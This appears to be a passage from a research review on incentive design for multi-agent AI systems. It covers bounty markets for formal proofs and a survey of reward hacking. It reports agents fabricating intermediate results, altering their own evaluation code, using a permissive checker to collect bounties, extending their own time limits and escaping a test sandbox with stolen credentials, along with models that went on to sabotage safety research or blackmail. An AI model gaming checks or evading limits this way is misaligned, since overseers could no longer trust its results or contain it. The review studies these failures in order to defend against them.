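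Current commercial models can also ignore payoffs they understand. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six players contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of its target, they risked losing their savings, with a stated probability. Reaching the target was worthwhile for the group only if this risk was above one half. Four models contributed about an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified the better-paying strategy at different levels of risk, yet their contributions barely changed with the risk.

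Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own cash payoff mattered. Most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving a full share at high risk. Telling a model to care about money may make it less generous without making it more sensitive to prices. The reward-seeking persona could have had the same effect in the task experiment, by making agents more willing to pass regardless of what the steps paid. Repeating C3 and C6 with a neutral persona would test this.

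Some evidence suggests that unpaid work gets neglected even without such a persona. In the information-sharing experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, helping others was unpaid. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 were told to maximise the group's revenue but reached only 17% of the attainable output. When a program answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, output was 15%. This test is more robust than the task experiment because it covered eight models with five runs each, but its bonus for sharing rewarded only one kind of help, and it did not vary the pay across several mandatory sub-tasks. No larger experiment that varies pay in this way seems to have been published.

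### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents in a group may also leave a task undone, whatever it pays, because each sees it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of models behaved less ethically than single models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why, using teams whose members shared a goal and had no individual pay.

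In the main experiment, each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, and wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs. The difference was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with two other models.

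Agents in teams tended to stay within their own module. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. Changing the behaviours directly would have given stronger evidence. The language model that identified them from the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

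The interventions are more convincing because Srinivasan and colleagues changed the teams' instructions and ran each version about 30 times per model. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looks for a related tendency in agents that cannot exchange messages, and proposes that a model's independent reasoning decays as social pressure grows.

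Diffusion of responsibility could explain why a third of the runs in C1 to C4 failed, even though no step there paid less than 0.67 per unit of time. It explains any difference between C3 and C6 less naturally, because both had three agents and the same warning. A condition with equal pay would show how many failures remain when agents have no badly paid step to avoid.

The warning in C3 to C6 also resembles the intervention that didn't reliably help the programmers, because both made everyone equally responsible. A designer could instead tell one agent to take any unclaimed steps in the last round. That agent would know that nobody else was going to do the work, but it might still refuse if it had a reward-seeking persona and the reward for the step was 0.25.

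## Case study of a bounty market for mathematical proofs

Huang and colleagues offered three agents three paid steps. In February 2026, Brown and colleagues offered four agents bounties in simulated dollars for proving 393 theorems, each with its own bounty, and let them work for 63 hours.

A proof checker tests each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. If every step passes, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, no matter who wrote the proof.

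Brown and colleagues took the idea of bounties from Flyspeck, a project led by the mathematician Thomas Hales. By 2014, Flyspeck had produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Brown and colleagues credit Hales with introducing the bounties but don't describe the amounts or their effect. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains that such work is easy to distribute because the definitions and lemma statements act as a specification, so a formal proof of any lemma advances the project, no matter who writes it. Flyspeck took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. Hales considers its weakest link to be one theorem statement that someone translated by hand from one proof system to another.

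### The rules of the market

The goal was to formalize the roughly 200 pages of algebraic topology in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 first translated the definitions and theorems into the language of a proof checker called Megalodon, without proving anything. Brown and colleagues repeated its prompt for about eight hours, until the agent reported no remaining problems. This produced 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements.

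The same agent set the prices. For each theorem, it estimated the length of a textbook proof, the difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the cost of the work at $100 an hour, assuming that all earlier results in the book were available. The bounties came to about 45,000 simulated dollars, an average of 115 per theorem. They roughly follow expected working time, so they are an attempt at the proportional pay that Banerjee and colleagues' theory recommends. But the experiment couldn't test whether such pay makes agents share their work, because the rules required agents to upload it frequently to a shared file.

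The agents were called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave. Two of them ran on OpenAI's Codex 5.3, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They all had the same rules and list of bounties, and Brown and colleagues assigned them no roles.

An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty. If another agent proved the theorem in that time, the bounty still went to the agent holding the lock. Each agent could hold at most ten locks. If the fee is not returned, a lock is worth buying when it raises the agent's chance of collecting the bounty by more than ten percentage points.

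Locks address the common objection that several people may work on a bounty when only the first to finish gets paid. A participant raised this objection in *Is there a bounty system?* (Khoriaty, 2024), a discussion among users of the proof assistant Lean. Another suggested auctioning a temporary exclusive right to claim a bounty. A lock gives an agent a similar right at a fixed price. But if the agent then works on something else, the theorem can sit idle for a day.

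Agents could also state new lemmas and offer bounties for them, so a stuck agent could pay another for the missing step. They could not change the original definitions or theorem statements, so that no agent could replace a hard theorem with an easy one and collect the same bounty.

Before each upload, agents had to run a guard script that compared the new file with the previous version and checked locks and balances. The first script read the file line by line and missed some violations, so Brown and colleagues wrote a stricter one. Agents ran the script themselves and it could not block an upload, so the market still depended on agents following the rules. Megalodon provided a stronger check. Its final version marked a proof as complete only if everything the proof relied on was either complete itself or on a list of permitted assumptions.

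### Speed and cost

The shared file grew from about 19,000 to 121,000 lines, at a rate of about 39,000 lines a day. In an earlier project, a single agent averaged about 7,000 lines a day over 60 days while formalising general topology from the same textbook.

The market's four agents wrote an average of about 9,700 lines each per day, 1.4 times the single agent's average. The true figure is a little higher because Dave joined late. But the single agent's pace varied. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) reports that the single agent wrote about 130,000 lines between 22 December and 4 January, or 9,300 a day. If both projects counted lines in the same way, each agent in the market was only about as fast as the single agent was in those two weeks.

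Most of the speed-up therefore probably came from having more agents. This is still a useful result, since four agents editing one file might have spent their time overwriting and duplicating each other's work.

The two projects also differed in other ways:

- The market's agents started with finished statements, and the eight hours spent writing them don't count towards the 63.
- They could build on the general topology that the earlier agent had formalised.
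- They probably used newer models than the earlier agent did for most of its run.
- Brown and colleagues had made Megalodon faster and its error messages clearer.
- The market ran for less than three days and covered different chapters.

The market was faster but cost more per line. Brown and colleagues estimate they spent about $150 of real money on model subscriptions, or roughly $1.50 per thousand new lines. Urban's two weeks cost about $100, or 80 cents per thousand lines.

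Line count is a poor measure of mathematical progress, as Brown and colleagues themselves warn. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a complete formalisation of the general topology chapters in 85,472 lines, using a proof assistant with much stronger automation. The earlier Megalodon project was still unfinished at 406,000 lines on the same chapters.

The market's project was also far from complete when the run ended. Brown and colleagues list 21 finished theorems with proofs of more than 400 lines. No agent had collected as much as 4,000 simulated dollars, so most of the 45,000 was still on offer.

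### How the agents divided the work

Each agent kept mostly to its own area. Bob worked on continuous deformations of paths and on covering spaces, Charlie on circles, disks and other geometric objects, Alice on the rules for joining paths together, and Dave on abstract group theory. No part of the project included work from all four agents.

Brown and colleagues attribute this division to the locks, the lemmas each agent happened to prove first and the differences between the models. Locks would likely have this effect because agents can't collect the bounty on a theorem that another agent has locked, which gives them a reason to work on something else instead of all pursuing the best-paid work. Familiarity may also have mattered, because an agent that has just proved several lemmas about covering spaces can probably prove the next one faster.

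The agents also used each other's results, most clearly in the proof that the fundamental group is a group. Its elements are loops, which are paths that start and end at a chosen point in a space. Two loops count as the same if one can be continuously deformed into the other, and following one loop and then another gives a third. To prove that loops combined this way form a group, the agents needed several supporting results, each with its own bounty.

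| Result | Proved by | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Every path can be deformed into itself | Bob | 30 |
| Joining paths still makes sense when deformed paths count as the same | Alice | 110 |
| Joining paths is associative | Alice | 275 |
| Staying at the point is a left identity | Alice | 150 |
| Staying at the point is a right identity | Alice | 165 |
| The reversed loop is a right inverse | Alice | 150 |
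| The reversed loop is a left inverse | Bob | 165 |
| The fundamental group is a group | Alice | 100 |

Alice collected 950 and Bob 195. The final theorem paid less than a tenth of the total because it was priced on the assumption that the supporting results were already available.

Bob also stated and proved 11 small theorems that had no bounty and that Alice used in the final proof. One is that every element of the group has a loop that represents it. Such results are too small to set bounties on in advance, but without them Alice would have had to go back to the underlying definitions each time.

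The trade in new lemmas was small. The new bounties that Brown and colleagues could trace to whoever offered them totaled 709 simulated dollars, less than 2% of the value of the original bounties.

| What happened to the bounty | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that offered it collected it | 279 | 39% |
| Another agent collected it | 114 | 16% |
| Nobody had collected it when the run ended | 312 | 44% |
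| An agent removed or rewrote the lemma | 4 | 1% |

If agents paid for these bounties from their own balances, an agent that collected its own bounty only got its money back. The 114 paid to other agents is therefore the best evidence of paid cooperation. It is about a tenth of what Alice and Bob earned from the results in the first table. Most of the cooperation needed no payment between agents, because they could freely use any lemma in the shared file.

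### Failures and repairs

Some prices were badly wrong. Charlie wrote an 800-line proof for a bounty of 10, or 1.25 per hundred lines. Brown and colleagues list proof lengths for four bounties in the fundamental-group table, which paid between 17 and 22 per hundred lines. Charlie's theorem was one of the book's exercises, which usually come without proofs, so the pricing agent had little to base its estimate on. Brown and colleagues did not change the prices, but told the agents to avoid exercises where possible, since exercises were less important and less profitable.

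Alice collected the bounty for a theorem about groups after Bob had done much of the work. Bob's proof had reached 3,716 lines and was almost finished, but Bob already held ten locks and so couldn't reserve the theorem. Alice replaced the proof with a complete one. The rules forbade agents from modifying each other's partial proofs, but the guard script apparently allowed the replacement because the theorem's statement had not changed. Brown and colleagues do not report a fix.

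The project lost little in this case, since the theorem now had a proof. The greater danger is that agents expecting this to happen may start hoarding their unfinished proofs. A designer could discourage hoarding by paying separately for finished parts of a long proof, or by letting an agent exceed the limit on locks for a theorem it has nearly proved.

Charlie collected bounties for incorrect theorems by using the wrong version of Megalodon. Kaliszyk calls this a "rule exploit" in a talk about the experiment, *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (2026), and explains that Charlie had found an older, more permissive checker. Neither the talk nor the paper establishes whether Charlie chose that version in order to collect the bounties. Brown and colleagues discovered the problem during manual checks, which they made several times a day, then reset Charlie's balance and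 tightened the rules for accepting proofs. Kaliszyk also reports that agents tampered with comments in the file, including some about locks. The stricter guard script checks for misused keywords in comments.

A market for human provers had a similar weakness. In about 2013, a website offered bitcoin for proofs in the proof assistant Coq. In Khoriaty's thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that whenever someone found a proof of a contradiction, people immediately claimed all the bounties, since any statement follows from a contradiction. A fault in the checker can therefore affect every unclaimed bounty, while a wrong price affects only one theorem. *Mathematics as a service* (2020) attributes the site's closure to bugs of this kind.

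The most damaging failure was in the definitions of sine and cosine. The agent that prepared the statements had defined them as a pair of continuous functions, $c$ for cosine and $s$ for sine, with these properties for all $x$ and $y$:

$$c(0)=1,\qquad s(0)=0,\qquad c(x)^2+s(x)^2=1,$$

$$c(x+y)=c(x)c(y)-s(x)s(y),\qquad s(x+y)=s(x)c(y)+c(x)s(y).$$

The real cosine and sine have these properties, but so do the constant functions $c=1$ and $s=0$. The standard way to study loops on a circle is to wrap a line around it using sine and cosine, which is impossible if the two functions might be constant. The agents never proved that the fundamental group of the circle is equivalent to the integers, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these definitions were part of the reason.

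Other results depended on the missing theorem about the circle, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a disk to itself leaves at least one point in place. The agents wrote three proofs leading to Brouwer's theorem, 7,683 lines in total, but the result is still conditional.

Brown and colleagues report no fix for this problem either. They had locked the definitions to stop agents from cheating, but this also left the mistake in place. Agents could add new definitions, and added five, but they could not earn a bounty for showing that an existing one was wrong. Such a bounty would have suited this market well, because the proof that the constant functions meet all the conditions is short and the checker could have verified it.

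### Whether prices steered the agents

The experiment had no comparison group working without bounties and didn't vary prices systematically, so it can't show whether the size of the bounties affected which theorems agents chose. Brown and colleagues don't claim that a market is the best arrangement, and they suggest comparing it with agents that simply cooperate.

Some of the agents' choices suggest that prices had a limited effect. The exercises were the worst-priced part of the book, but six of the 21 longest finished proofs have names that mark them as exercises, and so does the theorem that Alice took over from Bob. The agents may have done some of this work before they were told to avoid exercises.

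A preference for well-paid theorems would also have been hard to interpret. The rules told agents to put major theorems before exercises, both to earn more and to help the project, so agents might have chosen those theorems only because they were told to. A preference for theorems that looked easy for their price would be ambiguous too, because people repeatedly had to stop the agent in the Isabelle project from picking easy goals, even though that project had no bounties.

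The designer could easily run a better test by doubling the bounties on a randomly chosen half of the theorems and checking whether agents locked those sooner. Another run with the same models, statements and computing budget, but no bounties, would show whether the market increased output. Neither test would show whether bounties can move agents from one proof route to another, because the project required a proof of every theorem. Testing that would require theorems with two known proofs that rely on different lemmas.

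Brown and colleagues also propose adjusting prices as a theorem's difficulty becomes clearer. This would correct mistakes like the bounty of 10 for 800 lines, but rising prices can also encourage hoarding.

### Markets that replace unprofitable agents

*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, a workshop paper by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses profits and losses to decide how a community of theorem-proving agents evolves. Market signals also coordinate the agents, replacing a hand-built control program. In Brown and colleagues' market, by contrast, an agent that earned little carried on as before.

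Constantine and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ask whether evolutionary pressure produces more profitable agents, but agents could become more profitable without producing more proofs, either by seeking out overpriced lemmas or, like Charlie, by using a checker that accepts wrong proofs.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such selection to work. Agents bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose the agent that takes the last step in a proof earns 100 if it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time. It makes money on average only if it bids less than 60. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and new ones replace them. Competition pushes the winning bid towards 60, and the agent that prepared the last step receives that bid as its reward.

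The proof assumes that the same situation recurs many times with stable payoffs. A theorem needs to be proved only once, so a market for proofs would have to treat similar theorems as repetitions of the same situation.

### A shared leaderboard

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform that gives each open mathematical problem a public leaderboard and a discussion board but no bounty. Agents can download the best solutions so far and the program that scores them. The platform opened in March 2026, and by May its agents had beaten the best known results on 11 of 15 problems.

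One of these problems is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, without overlapping, in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement had 593. Several agents tried to fit 594 and gradually reduced the overlap, until a system called alpha_omega_agents found a different arrangement with far less. Other agents refined it, and one called KawaiiCorgi noticed that certain products of the spheres' coordinates were almost whole numbers. Making them exactly whole removed the overlap. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method, which led to an arrangement of 604.

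Taking a rival's solution and improving it, as Alice did with Bob's, is normal and expected on EinsteinArena. Two rules make this less harmful to the rival. An agent must beat the leading score by a minimum amount to take first place, so a trivial change is not enough. The leaderboard also keeps each agent's best score, so the earlier contributor still gets some credit.

Agents also posted advice that helped their competitors, although the ranking rewards each agent only for its own scores. Bianchi and colleagues point out this tension but don't resolve it. The agents may share because their training made them helpful, or because their operators told them to. The sharing's contribution to the records is also uncertain, because no comparable group of agents worked on the same problems in isolation.

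Bianchi and colleagues worry that a leaderboard may encourage agents to chase quick gains and neglect slower but more promising approaches. The scoring programs also needed repeated repairs. The one for the sphere problem now calculates to 80 digits, because ordinary precision could not distinguish a tiny overlap from none.

### Paying for negative results

Bounty markets, like the treasure-hunt game, pay nothing for discovering that an approach fails. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose letting research agents sell such findings. These sales face a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified: buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

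Tomašev and colleagues suggest a public register of experiments that doesn't reveal their results. Each laboratory would publish a hash, a short code computed from an experiment's settings. An agent planning the same experiment would find the matching hash and could pay to see the results. This works only if everyone describes experiments in the same terms, since even a small difference in the description produces a different hash.

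Paying for failures also gives agents a reason to produce them. Agents could run large numbers of pointless experiments to collect fees, or report false failures to mislead rivals. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require sellers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found the result worthless or false. They acknowledge that this favours well-funded laboratories, and the proposal is untested.

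Some negative results in mathematics would be easier to pay for because a proof checker can verify them. For a counterexample to a lemma, or a proof that a definition is faulty, the buyer doesn't need a deposit or an audit. But the checker can't verify that an agent made a serious attempt at a lemma and failed.

Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, instead propose rewarding both agents when one reproduces the other's result, which encourages the original agent to document its work. Oyama and colleagues recognise that two agents could collude by "reproducing" results they had made up.

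A designer can avoid deciding what negative results are worth by granting resources before the work starts. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand agents in which groups apply for computing time. Three judge models score the proposals, and the best proposals receive grants. A group that reports a failure keeps its full grant, although its reputation may suffer. The groups' papers include negative results and a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

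This system replaces the difficulty of pricing results with that of judging proposals. Agents can write proposals with almost no effort, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. The judge model responsible for rewarding bold ideas scored proposals about 12 points lower out of 100 than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether this is because bold proposals are rare or because the judge is too strict. They also haven't compared the system with other ways of organising agents using the same amount of computing.

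## Recorded cases of gaming rewards for partial results

Charlie's use of a permissive checker in the proof market was a case of reward hacking, which raises the measured reward without serving the designer's goal. Agents rewarded for partial results can do this in four main ways. They can repeat a step that earns a reward, pad or split their work so that it contains more such steps, produce something that meets the wording of a sub-task but not its purpose, or alter the check. These categories overlap, but they call for different remedies. For example, limiting how often a step can earn its reward does not stop an agent that can edit the check.

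### Repeating a rewarded step

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) points out that the points for targets were a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The agent therefore kept the points it gained on every lap.

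Language models can exploit rewards for reasoning steps in a similar way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems using a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. In one version of the training, the models learned to write high-scoring steps describing how they would approach a problem, then stop without solving it.

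Cheng and colleagues blame the way reinforcement learning usually assigns credit, which is to add each step's score to the scores of all later steps. Suppose a model restates a problem, describes a plan and then makes a calculation error, and the reward model scores these steps 0.8, 0.7 and −0.5.

| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
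| Describing a plan | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Calculating, with an error | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Summing the step scores makes the first two steps more likely and the calculation less likely. The model could raise its total from 1.0 to 1.5 by stopping after the plan, and to 2.2 by adding another planning step worth 0.7. Using only the lowest score makes all three steps less likely, as a reward for the final answer would if the answer was wrong. Extra planning then doesn't help, because another good step can't raise the lowest score.

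In this method, which Cheng and colleagues call PURE, a step's credit is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w,\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the worst step. Existing training programs can keep their usual summing if they first replace each score with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i .$$

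When $T$ is small, this leaves the lowest score almost unchanged and shrinks the others to nearly zero. With $T=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the three scores above become roughly 0, 0 and −0.5, so their sum from any step onwards is about −0.5.

Worst-step credit removes the extra gain from adding more planning, but it does not correct the step scores. If a correct solution has steps worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and a response that consists only of planning has three steps worth 0.8, the planning response still scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. When step scores are summed instead, the planning response leads by 0.4 after three steps, and its lead grows with every planning step the model adds.

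### Results and remaining hacks

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Supplying the correct final answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With worst-step credit, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps. The next table gives the average test scores for three small models trained with worst-step credit, final-answer rewards, or both.

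| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and a tenth of the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for the second model trained with step scores only, but the five results they list average 48.3. Step scores therefore worked about as well as final answers, and they needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

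The combination did best with all three models, but for the model that scored 53.3, most of the five-point lead over rewarding final answers alone comes from one 40-question test, on which the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four tests. The other two models had smaller but more evenly spread gains. All the scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

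When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, hacking eventually returned in every run. They also tracked the number of correct answers, without using it in training, and it fell sharply at around training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", a birthday greeting or nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, regardless of whether anything follows. Including correct final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

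A third hack arose because training compared each answer's steps with the average step in other answers. Answers with more steps were penalized more, so the model learned to write everything as one very long step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by making the comparison per token. Worst-step credit addresses only the first of the three hacks.

Training could still fail when final answers were checked. In a run that rewarded both steps and final answers but doubled the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the verifier accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from repetitive answers, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

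Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of step scores in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Process reward models are often better at choosing between finished solutions than models that score whole answers. Their advantage is less clear in training, where their noisier scores may lead to severe reward hacking. A model that generates thousands of answers during training has many more chances to find a scoring mistake than one whose finished answers are only ranked.

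### Padding and splitting work

An agent can also collect more reward by adding easy steps that are correct but unnecessary. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a method that uses a judge model to find the faulty steps in each answer. Tokens receive $W_{\text{whole}}$ if the answer is correct and zero if it is wrong, and tokens in faulty steps lose $W_{\text{process}}$ in either case.

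When the penalty for faulty steps was too high, the model learned to write long series of simple, correct statements. Its answers grew longer and earned more reward per token, but fewer of them were correct. Xie and colleagues solved this by making the reward for a correct answer, $W_{\text{whole}}$, larger than the penalty for faulty steps, $W_{\text{process}}$, for example 2 and 1. A correct answer then averages at least 1 per token however many faulty steps it contains, while a wrong answer averages at most zero. With the weights reversed, a correct answer would average below zero if more than half of it was faulty, and a wrong answer made up of harmless statements would score higher.

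Agents can similarly game rewards for sub-tasks by splitting off trivial ones. Gandhi and colleagues' agents launched many sub-agents on trivial jobs when each success earned a bonus, but not when the bonus depended on the success rate. A designer can also guard against this by fixing the list of rewarded sub-tasks beforehand, as in the proof market, but then the designer won't reward unanticipated lemmas like Bob's.

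### Meeting the letter of a sub-task

Long projects often rely on quick checks of intermediate results, such as whether a file exists and has the right format. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often models exploit such checks. Thirteen models worked on four kinds of six-step project, including data processing and the analysis of computer logs. In some tests, they had to complete several steps in a row, each using the result of the previous one.

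In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model in five steps and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and found that it checked only for a model file and three numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up plausible numbers. The submission passed the automatic checks, but recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

Made-up intermediate results and skipped steps accounted for 31% of the exploits in the study, more than any other category. Another 24% used answers or clues that the designer had left in files the agent could read. The prompts did not promise payment or mention scoring, so the models probably learned this behavior in earlier training.

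The share of attempts that used an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same underlying model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, used exploits in only 0.6% of attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although the two models' training differed in other ways. All 13 models are at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

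Every model Thaman tested exploited loopholes more often when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the same loopholes in place. The rate of exploitation rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A designer who tests a reward schedule only on easy sub-tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents will exploit it.

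Thaman also reports that exploits became much more common when agents had to complete five steps in a row. The evidence for this is weaker, because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% for five-step chains is about five chains out of 65. The fifth step was also the first whose result the agents couldn't check for themselves, so the chain's length may not have been the cause.

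Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the files used for scoring, restricting what agents could read, requiring stricter formats and verifying each step. The share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). For a designer who rewards sub-tasks, the most relevant of these measures is recomputing intermediate results instead of only checking that they exist.

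### Altering the check

Agents that write and run their own experiments can often change how those experiments are scored. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI in which agents repeatedly modify a research program and keep the highest-scoring version. In one project, the agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve maths problems. The score was the trained model's accuracy on a set of validation problems.

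In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agents changed how the system measured accuracy. The trained model was supposed to answer each problem once, but in the agents' version it answered several times and submitted the most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training.

Neither the automatic evaluator nor the written checklists for each experiment caught the change. Lange and colleagues found it in a manual audit and excluded the affected programs. Even without those programs, Kimi K3 reached high scores faster and more consistently than the other models in the comparison, so it could also make progress without the hack.

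The instructions were partly at fault because they called for a better training method without requiring the evaluation to stay the same. None of the checklists included that requirement either. Taking the most common of several answers is a legitimate technique in other projects. The simplest protection would be to run the evaluation in a separate program that the agents can't modify.

Sakana AI had seen a related problem before. Lange and colleagues recall that an earlier version of the system edited its own code to extend its time limit.

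A far more serious case occurred in 2026 during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Two models, which OpenAI had made less likely than usual to refuse such work, broke out of the isolated test environment. They used stolen credentials and flaws in outside systems to reach the test's solutions on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was an extreme way to score well, and it shows that protecting the scoring files may not be enough if an agent could reach the answers elsewhere.

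### Finding hacks in research work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked for reward hacking in o3's work on research engineering tasks by checking runs with unusually high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). After finding hacking in three families of tasks, its evaluators read every run in those families and found many more attempts. They had missed most of these because the attempts hadn't produced a high score.

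The high-score method didn't work on another set of tasks, because many of them were pass or fail. METR used a second model to search those runs for suspicious behaviour, but this also led to many false alarms. Bounties for sub-tasks are usually pass or fail too, so a hacked lemma earns the same amount as a genuine one, and the designer can't detect the hack from the payment.

Using a model to find hacks in transcripts is also unreliable. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with HackBench, a collection of 169 transcripts of AI research work. A typical transcript contains more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one is part of a hack. Monitoring models had to identify the exact commands involved in each hack. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms.

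Li and colleagues inserted the hacks in 128 of the transcripts, because agents in preliminary tests rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it. Real hacks may be easier or harder to find than inserted ones. Every transcript contains at least one hack, so the score doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that hadn't hacked.

The finding about instructions is encouraging because telling agents not to hack takes almost no effort, but designers can't rely on it completely. Li and colleagues still found 41 transcripts with natural hacks, and a general prohibition may not cover a change that the agent considers acceptable, such as the new way of measuring accuracy in Sakana AI's project.

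Hacking can be much more frequent on tasks that reward speed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents had to write faster programs for graphics processors. The starting agent hacked in 55% of cases, and an agent that people had designed hacked in 39%. An automatic process then repeatedly rewrote the starting agent's software and selected versions by their scores on other tasks. The hacking rate fell to 39% partway through and 32% later.

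The fall is surprising, because one might expect selecting agents by their scores to favour those that inflate their scores. The study doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible, and even the final agent hacked in about a third of cases. The study's rates can't be compared directly with Thaman's, because the tasks and the definitions of an exploit differed.

### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

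A model that learns to exploit one reward may also behave worse in unrelated situations. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained on coding tasks with loopholes went on to fake agreement with their training goals and sabotage safety research. The researchers' most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to exploit them, but its misbehaviour did not spread to other situations.

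In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by hacking, and they described some loopholes in the prompt. After learning to hack, the model was more likely to misbehave in unrelated simulations, such as one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a new monitoring system. With inoculation prompting, it behaved in these simulations much like models that had never learned to hack.

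Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same benefit by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers about hacking became more favourable, but once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's answers about hacking are therefore a poor guide to how training on a flawed reward will change it.

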